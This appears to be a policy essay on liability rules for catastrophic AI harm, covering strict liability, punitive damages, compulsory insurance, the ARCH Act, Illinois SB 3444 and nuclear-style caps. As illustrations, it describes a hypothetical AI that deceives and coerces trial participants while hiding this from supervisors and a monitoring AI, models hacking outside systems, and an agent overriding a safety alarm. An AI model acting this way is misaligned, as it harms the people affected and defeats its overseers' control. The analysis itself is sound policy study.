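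Supporters of one set of rules can point out that negligence law already requires more care when a company could foresee greater harm. Courts assess the risk as it stood before anyone was hurt, so a risk of 120 scattered deaths counts as much as an equal risk of 120 deaths in one place. But a careful developer pays nothing under negligence law, however many people die. A legislature that wants careful developers to pay for disasters has to go beyond negligence. It could do so without setting a threshold number of deaths, by naming the dangerous activity in advance, such as releasing a model that can help design a pathogen, and applying strict liability from the first death.

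## The case for stricter liability for catastrophic harm

Most of an AI system's expected harm can come from an event that has never happened. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The accident adds $1 million a year to the expected harm and the catastrophe adds $100 million, so about 99 percent of the expected harm comes from a disaster the system will almost certainly never cause. Supporters of stricter liability for catastrophes think the law should be designed mainly to address that risk.

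A pandemic could plausibly cause a loss of $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

Courts and insurers would learn about the $100 million accident from past claims, but not about the catastrophe. The argument does not depend on an accurate forecast. If the real chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower than assumed, it would still account for half of the expected harm. At 1 in a billion, it would account for about 1 percent, and it would make sense to design the rules around smaller accidents.

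Ordinary liability handles catastrophic risk badly, because no developer could pay for a $10 trillion loss and a careful developer owes nothing under negligence law. The gap in negligence law matters more if a lot of danger remains even when developers are careful. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it does, because nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably safe as they become more capable.

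In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), Georgia Tech business law professor Deven Desai draws on the industry's own admissions. Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing describes at length the extraordinary risks its models could pose. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies selling shares have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Roll Call reports that AI companies have also disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. Those incidents show that the danger is real, but negligence law could deal with them if better containment would have prevented them.

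Desai traces strict liability for dangerous activities to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which a Lancashire mill owner's reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because someone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes does so at his own risk. Desai thinks a lawyer could use the same rule against a company that loses control of a model kept in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. The rule fits that case better than a disaster that follows a model's release, because it concerns things that escape.

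### Charging for disasters that have not happened

Weil treats AI risk as a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. The textbook response is to make the creator pay. A tax works well for greenhouse gases, because each tonne does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks AI is closer to the opposite case, because the danger added by one developer's decision is hard to measure, but investigators can often trace an accident to a particular system. He would therefore make developers pay through lawsuits, and would change the law in three ways.

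The first change, strict liability, gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard a court would expect. It could spend $5 million on research with an even chance of finding a way to prevent $20 million in injuries. Under negligence law, the developer gains nothing from the research because it already owes nothing for those injuries. Strict liability would make it pay for them, so the research would save it $10 million on average, twice what it costs.

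Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and the required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A model that can only draft letters might need very little coverage, while one that could help design a pathogen might need billions of dollars. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money from investors to do without one, couldn't release the model. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation. Its advantage is that an overconfident developer would have to convince an insurer with its own money at risk to cover the model, and would start paying for the risk on the day of release.

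Insurance alone would not make the developer pay for the worst outcomes. An insurer that sold a $10 billion policy would lose at most $10 billion. A 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster would add only $100,000 a year to the insurer's expected claims, compared with $100 million a year in expected harm.

Because of that gap, his third and most unusual change is to collect for the catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 in harm to each, or $10 million in total.

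The failure shows that the developer released a system that could deceive the people in charge of it and might have done far worse. In Weil's example, the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

### How large the award must be

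A $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a smaller accident was certain to happen. If the trial had just a one in ten chance of failing in a way that led to a lawsuit, the developer could expect to pay only $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. The award has to be larger when smaller accidents are rarer:

*punitive damages per smaller accident = (chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe) ÷ chance of a smaller accident*

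For the system with a 1 percent annual chance of a $100 million accident, the expected cost of a catastrophe is also $100 million a year. The smaller accident happens about once a century, so a single award has to cover a hundred years of catastrophic risk. That award is $100 million divided by 1 percent, or $10 billion, which is 100 times the compensation for the accident.

A rich developer would need a slightly smaller award, because it would also lose everything it had if the catastrophe happened. If it were worth $500 billion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year would already give it an expected loss of $5 million a year. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion would supply the other $95 million. The table shows what such a developer could expect to pay each year.

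| Rule | For the smaller accident | For the catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, after reasonable care | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability alone | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability with $9.5 billion in punitive damages | $96 million | $5 million | $101 million |
| Expected harm to society | $1 million | $100 million | $101 million |

Suppose a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would prevent $50 million in expected harm, so the developer should install it. Under strict liability alone, installing it would save the developer only $2.5 million a year, so the developer would leave it out. If punitive damages were added and recalculated for the lower risk, installing it would save the developer $50 million.

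### Proof, payment and the Constitution

In an ordinary case, the victim has to prove what happened. Under this plan, someone also has to prove how likely a catastrophe that didn't happen was, how bad it would have been, and how likely the smaller accident was. An error in any of these estimates causes a proportionate error in the award. The award would be $1 billion if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, $10 billion at 1 in 100,000, and $100 billion at 1 in 10,000. The developer's own risk assessments would often be the best evidence, which might discourage it from writing them down.

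A $10 billion award also works only against a company that can pay it. A developer worth $2 billion could lose at most $2 billion in the smaller accident, so its expected cost would be about $20 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but California and New York don't let companies insure against punitive damages, on the theory that insurance would defeat the punishment. A legislature that adopted the plan would have to make an exception to that rule.

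Weil calls the legal barriers "formidable". He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, because punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. States can make that change, but they can't change the constitutional limits on the size of awards. At the nine-to-one ratio that *State Farm v. Campbell* usually treats as the maximum, the victims of the $100 million accident could collect $900 million in punitive damages, which is 9 percent of what the formula requires. At one to one, they could collect 1 percent. The Supreme Court also regards the reprehensibility of the defendant's conduct as the most important factor in judging an award, and the conduct of a developer that took every known precaution is not very reprehensible.

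A state could try to avoid these limits by charging the developer an annual fee of $100 million. It would then need to estimate the risk before any accident, the difficulty that led Weil to prefer lawsuits to a tax.

Awards this large would also give a few people enormous windfalls. The participants in the drug trial would each receive 200 times their loss because of a disaster that didn't happen. Deterrence doesn't depend on who gets the money, though, and some states already take a share of punitive damages, including Indiana, which takes three quarters. A more basic limitation, which Weil accepts, is that the plan works poorly if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller accidents first.

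### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a simpler proposal. The institute published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause any of these:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
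- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or accumulate over any twelve months, and property damage also accumulates over twelve months. Unlike the three state statutes, the bill doesn't limit how the model must have caused the harm. The infrastructure category has no minimum loss.

The tunnel fire, which killed a hundred people, would qualify if a frontier model wrote the code. The model's developer would have to pay even if it had been careful and an engineer had reviewed the code. Under existing law, the victims' families might have a clear claim only against a bankrupt contractor.

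Under the twelve-month rule, the 120 patients who die in 120 homes count as one catastrophe, even if the model gave them different kinds of bad advice. Deaths caused by different models from the same developer also count together. If the fire had killed 99 people, a death that same year from an unrelated chatbot answer might bring the total to 100 and make the developer strictly liable for all of them.

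Counted this way, whether a developer reaches the threshold depends heavily on how many users it has. A company with a billion users would reach 100 deaths if its models killed one user in ten million each year. A company with 50 million users would have only 50 deaths, and stay below the threshold, even if its models were ten times as deadly per user. A rule aimed at exceptional danger could therefore apply only to the safer company.

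The bill covers developers that have done a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a threshold each state could change, and have a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. It applies to development and training as well as release, so a victim of a model that escaped during testing would have a claim. Product liability law would probably not provide one.

All frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, meaning that victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. This protects victims if one developer is insolvent, but another may have to cover its share. Suppose a model causes $20 billion in harm. The company that built the base model is a quarter responsible, and another frontier developer that retrained it is three quarters responsible but worth only $5 billion. The victims can collect the whole $20 billion from the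 first company, which can then demand $15 billion from the second but will recover at most $5 billion. The first company therefore bears at least $15 billion, although its own share is $5 billion.

Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of the release, including those caused by modified versions. A small company that removed the model's safeguards would usually fall outside the bill, because it had never done a large enough training run. The original developer would be strictly liable for the resulting catastrophe, while victims would have to rely on ordinary law to sue the company that made the model dangerous. The five-year rule also doesn't help when investigators can't tell whose weights an attacker used.

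The ARCH Act exempts deployers, distributors, cloud hosts, universities and ordinary users unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer, though they remain liable under other laws. The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill (2026) would instead let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The ARCH Act also voids contracts that would make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill, and overrides terms of service that force victims into arbitration.

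Like California's Assembly Bill 316, the ARCH Act would stop a developer from arguing that its model had acted autonomously. It would also rule out the defence that the model acted unexpectedly or with its own intention, and would declare that a model is not a legal person and can't bear responsibility.

Another clause could undermine the bill's own threshold by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law". Because the bill also preserves every other legal claim, the family of one person killed by a pathogen could argue that ordinary strict liability already applies, regardless of the number of deaths. The developer would reply that the legislature meant to change the rule only for catastrophes, which fits the bill's stated purpose, but the clause itself has no such limit.

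*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Both are good reasons to change the law, but they apply as much to one injured patient as to 500. The paper also claims that frontier AI stays highly dangerous even with safeguards. This is a better argument for treating catastrophes differently, though it supports a rule based on what a model can do more than one based on how many people die.

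The ARCH Act does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages, so it would do little about losses that no company can pay. For the system in the table, it would add only the $5 million a year that strict liability collects for the catastrophe. The $100 million accident would remain under ordinary law if it damaged only property. The bill would make the biggest difference for disasters like the tunnel fire, which are large enough to reach the threshold but small enough for a rich developer to pay for. Weil's plan depends on strict liability in smaller cases, because he expects to collect the money there.

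### Strict liability in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed strict liability that does not focus on catastrophic harm. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, inviting comment before a bill is introduced. The draft is meant to hold developers accountable for harm caused by their AI agents, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Stanciuc describes the draft as making developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

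These accounts describe liability triggered by harm that an agent causes, and none of them mentions a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under such a rule, the person whom an agent allegedly removed from an Australian fitness class would have the same sort of claim as the owner of a wrecked power station. If a careful developer's agents caused a thousand separate losses of $50,000 in a year, every victim could sue, while the ARCH Act would cover none of them. However, a rule about agents might not cover a chatbot that only explained how to culture a pathogen.

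The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democratic lawmakers were thus working on the two problems separately.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He was testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September about the national security risks of AI agents that hack other systems. He also praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", and said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already hold companies accountable. He shared the concern that the need to prove intent could limit criminal hacking laws.

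Roll Call's account of the hearing does not tie Ohm's recommendation to the size of the harm. His praise for the common law is also compatible with asking Congress to act, because courts can apply an existing rule about carelessness to an AI agent but are much less likely to drop the carelessness requirement on their own.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was then planning a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so that standard would help fewer victims than Ohm's. The bill he later introduced with Senator Chris Murphy covers both civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). As Stanciuc describes it, the bill's requirement of reasonable limits sounds closer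 to negligence.

The Trump administration prefers existing law but has sometimes used language that goes further. Eastland reports that on 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. Taken literally, that would include harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. But the task force threatened only unspecified consequences, and its statement gives victims no new right to sue.

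### The cost to innovation

Republicans at the September hearing worried that new rules would help China catch up, and many economists would add that AI companies create benefits they can't charge for. Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits, but developers usually receive only some of them.

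Suppose the system in the table earns its developer $90 million a year before liability and gives users $200 million in benefits beyond what they pay. With a liability bill of $101 million, the developer would lose $11 million a year and wouldn't release the system. But the $30 million safeguard would reduce the liability bill to $51 million, leaving a profit of $9 million. Liability would then lead the developer to make the system safer and still release it, which is the result Weil expects in most cases.

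If the system earned only $60 million, the developer would lose $21 million a year even with the safeguard. It would withhold a service worth $260 million a year to itself and its users, although the safeguard and the remaining risk would cost only $81 million. Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for useful kinds of AI. A subsidy of a little more than $21 million would be enough here, and better than letting every developer impose risks on strangers. The plan is politically weak because a legislature can pass the liability rule without ever passing the subsidy.

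Weil argues that detailed regulation would inhibit innovation more than liability would for the same gain in safety, because agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them. Some of the agencies' rules would be too strict and others too lax. A developer held liable for the full cost of the risk could choose whichever precautions worked best.

His answer to the worry about China is weaker. Strict liability has little effect on a company whose assets American courts can't reach. He suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is practical. The ARCH Act would apply to any model that people could use from within the state, wherever its developer was based, which would give victims a valid claim against a foreign developer but wouldn't help them collect damages.

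### The problem of guessed probabilities

A court can apply strict liability without estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so the objection about guesswork applies only to the punitive damages and, to a lesser extent, the insurance requirement.

Weil argues that every attempt to reduce AI risk depends on a guess about how likely catastrophe is, whether a regulator, a donor or a jury makes it. A jury at least guesses after a system has failed and can use what the failure revealed. He is right about the timing, but a jury that has just seen an AI system deceive and injure a hundred people may overestimate how close it came to killing a million.

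A regulator can also manage with a much rougher estimate of the risk than a jury can. The $30 million safeguard is worth installing if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 6 in a million, so a regulator needs to know only whether the risk exceeds that level, whereas a jury setting punitive damages needs the actual probability.

Jury errors in estimating the risk would not cancel out across cases. If the correct award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, half will award $100 billion and half will award $1 billion. The average award will be $50.5 billion, about five times the correct amount. This is a strong reason for a legislature or an expert body to set the figures for each type of dangerous capability, and for juries to decide whether the accident revealed that capability. The figures could still be wrong, but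 developers and insurers would know them before release.

### Liability without fault

Somebody has to bear the loss from an accident, even when neither the developer nor the victims did anything wrong. Strict liability places that loss on the developer, who chose to create the risk and expected to profit from it, rather than on victims who had no say. This can seem unfair to the developer, but being held strictly liable doesn't imply misconduct, because the rule treats accidents as one of the costs of the business.

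The objection is stronger when a criminal misuses the model, but courts have held careful companies liable even then. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings. A developer whose model was stolen and used in an attack would be in a similar position to those companies. A developer that sold access to a customer who turned out to be a terrorist could argue that it was more like a shop that sold the explosives.

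Punitive damages without fault are much harder to defend. The public would take a $10 billion award to mean that a careful developer had behaved outrageously, when its purpose was to charge for risk. A legislature could avoid that problem by creating a separate "catastrophic risk charge" with no finding of misconduct, although courts might still apply the constitutional limits on punitive damages to it.

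Fairness doesn't support a threshold of 100 deaths for stricter liability. If a careful developer should compensate the families of 100 people killed by a danger that care couldn't remove, because it exposed those people to that danger, it should also compensate the family of one person killed by the same danger. A legislature might still choose a threshold to keep insurance affordable or to win votes.

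## The case for limiting liability for catastrophic harm

Two proposals would limit what AI developers owe after a catastrophe. A liability shield, which Illinois legislators considered in 2026, bars victims' claims if the developer has met conditions set in advance, such as publishing a safety plan. A liability cap, modeled on the rules for nuclear power, limits the total a developer can owe, and its supporters usually combine it with strict liability.

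### The Illinois shield

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways:

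- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

The developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety protocol summarising how it tests for critical harms, what level of risk makes it act, which safeguards it uses and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases the model, it would have to publish a transparency report summarising the test results.

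These conditions are easy to meet. The bill sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, and developers may redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security. The protocol must explain "whether and how" outsiders will check the company's work, so a company could write that none will. It must also describe how the company will monitor a model for harm after release, but the shield depends only on whether the company followed the protocol before release. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

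A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety code adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with another state's similar law would also count. OpenAI signed the European code in 2025 and has had a testing agreement with the US government since 2024, so it could probably have claimed the shield with little change to its practices. Its lawyers might have argued that such an agreement excuses recklessness, because the bill treats a developer with one as complying with the whole subsection, including the recklessness condition. A court would probably reject that reading.

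### What a careless developer would owe

Suppose an AI agent runs a private water company's treatment plant unsupervised. The agent's developer releases an update without running a test that any careful developer would have run. The agent then overrides an alarm and poisons the water supply. The developer was negligent but not reckless, because recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk and nobody at the developer knew about the fault.

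If 90 people die and nobody else is badly hurt, the developer owes damages under ordinary law, which would be $900 million at $10 million per death. If 110 people die, and the agent's behaviour would have been a crime had a human done it, the developer owes nothing. The 110 families could still sue the water company, since the shield protects only developers, but the water company is much less likely than the developer to have $1.1 billion.

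Serious injuries count towards the threshold of one hundred, so the liability shield can apply well before the hundredth death. If 90 people die and ten survivors suffer organ damage, neither the families nor the survivors can collect from the developer. Most disasters that kill 90 people will seriously injure at least ten more.

The trial could also be strange. To get the shield, the developer would have to argue that its own agent had behaved like a criminal while no human was in control, and the victims would argue that the agent had made an innocent mistake. The court would have to decide whether overriding an alarm was equivalent to a reckless killing, even though recklessness depends on a state of mind.

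The shield would not cover the tunnel fire because an engineer reviewed the code. A careless developer could therefore be liable for a hundred deaths caused by a software error but not for a hundred deaths caused by a nerve agent that its model helped someone make.

### OpenAI's support and its retreat

SB 3444 was an OpenAI initiative (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. At the April hearing, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, said that smaller companies struggle to keep up with a patchwork of state laws. He warned that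 some companies might stop operating in Illinois if its rules were unusual. These are good reasons for states to adopt similar rules, but not for victims of the largest disasters to lose their claims.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior told Munis that the bill set the bar very low, because a company's state of mind usually doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. That comparison assumes strict liability, which American courts may never apply to AI developers. But the bill would also protect developers that are liable under ordinary negligence rules. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

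Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told the hearing that at least three leading developers had reported that their models might give novices meaningful help in building biological weapons. The bill would have removed liability for this danger, among others.

OpenAI changed its position in May. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state Senate in written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align safety standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. Her explanation is hard to accept because the bill contained little else. It didn't require any developer to publish a safety protocol, and a developer that published none would only have gone without immunity.

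The committee considering SB 3444 had its deadline extended three times. On 22 May the bill returned to the Assignments committee, which decides where Senate bills go next, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It hasn't moved since, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

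Haykel describes a better version of this exchange than SB 3444, in which governments could offer immunity as a "carrot" in return for transparency and independent audits. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate a danger or write it down, because the victims' lawyers may later obtain its records. In principle, an immune company could be fully open with auditors, who might then prevent a disaster.

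OpenAI still favours prevention over liability, but it no longer asks for immunity in return. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) for stronger federal testing to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". He also supports mandatory audits and incident reporting.

Immunity makes people safer only if the audits prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Under negligence law, a developer that can pay its debts expects to owe $20 million a year without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it buys the safeguard. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing either way unless omitting the safeguard was reckless. An auditor with the power to require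 the safeguard could make up for the lost incentive, but SB 3444 did not provide for one.

Illinois later required disclosure without offering immunity through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law's "safe harbor" lets a developer comply through a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. This spares developers duplicate paperwork but does not affect victims' claims.

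A state that can require companies to disclose information has little reason to give up its residents' right to sue in exchange for it. Immunity is more useful for getting information that companies could easily hide, such as reports of near misses, and even then it can be much narrower than a ban on lawsuits. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but a passenger who was hurt can still sue.

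### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Liability caps have a longer history. In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't sell enough cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts available for one accident as of July 2025:

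| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared pool | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No set amount |

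The total is a little over $16 billion. Owners pay a yearly premium for the site insurance, averaging about $1.1 million at a site with one reactor. They pay into the shared pool only after an accident, and the owner of a reactor in Arizona would have to help pay for an accident in Georgia. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), these payments can't exceed $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The pool would therefore collect about $2.3 billion a year, and paying out in full would take more than six years.

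The Act also channels liability, directing claims to one source of money. The insurance covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including the reactor's designer and contractors, so victims can collect from the same fund whichever company was at fault. Many European countries go further and let victims sue only the plant's operator, which is liable even if it was careful. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty among mostly western European countries, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national governments at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

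The Act makes American operators strictly liable only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release of radiation that causes substantial harm outside the plant. Otherwise, they can argue that they were careful.

Victims depend heavily on this fund because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. If payments will exceed 15 percent of the money available, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding which claims to pay first.

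### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor happened in 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, about half of the $140 million in site insurance then available.

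Few tort systems could have paid evacuated families that quickly. But the claims never reached the shared pool or the cap, because the plant released little radiation. The commission also decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the part of the Act that makes operators strictly liable didn't apply.

Japan has faced a much larger loss. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly and exclusively liable, with no cap. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, its operator, TEPCO, couldn't pay all the claims with its own money, so the government had to finance it. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion. The American scheme would raise about a quarter of that, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

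### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Supporters answer that the Act guarantees compensation that lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly.

The critics are right that the cap subsidizes the nuclear industry. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the limit, and reactor owners pay nothing for creating that risk. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $76 billion in damage, the $60 billion above the cap would amount to a subsidy of $600,000 per reactor each year. If the chance were 1 in a million, the subsidy would be $60,000. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the annual subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor,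 less than 1 percent of the cost of producing power at a new plant.

Supporters are right that some victims do better under the Act. If a utility worth $5 billion caused an accident that did $76 billion in damage, ordinary tort law would let victims collect at most $5 billion plus whatever insurance the utility had chosen to buy. Under the Act they could collect about $16 billion. But the extra money comes from the compulsory insurance and the shared pool, and a law can require both without capping liability. Before Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, it required operators to arrange €2.5 billion in cover but didn't limit their liability to that amount.

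### Strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI

Cristian Trout (2024), then an independent researcher, proposes a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He would apply it only to "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might identify them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the kind of threat or the target. Because the definition includes near misses, an agent taking over part of the power grid for an hour might qualify even if nobody died.

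A developer would be strictly liable for these events but could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

Liability would also be exclusive, so only the developer would pay. This makes better use of the insurance available. Suppose a developer, a cloud host and three deployers could each be liable for the same $10 billion accident. Each would want $10 billion in cover, so insurers would have to commit $50 billion. If only the developer could be liable, $10 billion would be enough.

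Finally, liability would be limited. The next table compares what a developer would owe under three rules, using damages of $10 million per death. It assumes that Trout's system starts at 100 deaths and caps liability at $20 billion, and both of those figures are only for illustration. It also assumes that the deaths are of a kind the Illinois shield would cover and that the developer has met the shield's publication conditions.

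| Rule and developer | 90 deaths | 110 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, careless | $900 million | $1.1 billion | $100 billion |
| Ordinary negligence, careful | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Illinois shield, careless | $900 million | $0 | $0 |
| Illinois shield, careful | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability with cap, careless | $900 million | $1.1 billion | $20 billion |
| Strict liability with cap, careful | $0 | $1.1 billion | $20 billion |

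Trout's plan is therefore harsher than current law on careful developers. It is more lenient only on careless developers who cause losses above the cap. The ARCH Act would also make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but without a cap.

Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so Trout thinks a high cap backed by compulsory insurance would be an improvement. Without a cap, he expects premiums high enough to discourage responsible companies as well as reckless ones. He also thinks that developers facing liability above about $200 billion would mostly scale back their work rather than take more care, and the public would lose some of the benefits of AI.

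The argument about premiums is the weakest. An insurer's exposure depends on the limit in its policy, whatever the law says about the developer's total liability. If the state required $20 billion in insurance and left the developer liable for anything above that, the insurer would still pay no more than $20 billion. The cap mainly protects the developer's shareholders. It may still encourage investment in useful systems, as Congress hoped a cap would in nuclear power, but that benefit has to justify leaving some victims unpaid.

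Trout also wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay, and $200 billion may no longer be high enough. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Its shares would fall sharply after a catastrophe, so it could pay far less than that in damages, but a $200 billion cap might still prevent victims from collecting money they otherwise could have.

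Compulsory insurance is the stronger half of the plan. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they will take risks that others avoid. A premium makes them pay for the risk now, at a price they do not set. He expects insurers to pool their money to cover catastrophic losses, which would also give them a reason to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

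In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) narrows his earlier proposal and recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that would insure only catastrophic risks. It would cover a few major developers, none of which could meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. He argues that insurance adds less for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because customers can already punish a dangerous product by leaving. He also finds that insurers can do more to improve safety when liability falls on one party or doesn't depend on fault. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could benefit from such a requirement, though the company did not fund the research.

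### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Of the industries examined in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), civilian nuclear power is the most direct parallel to frontier AI. In both industries, a very rare accident could cost more than any company can pay. The paper accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

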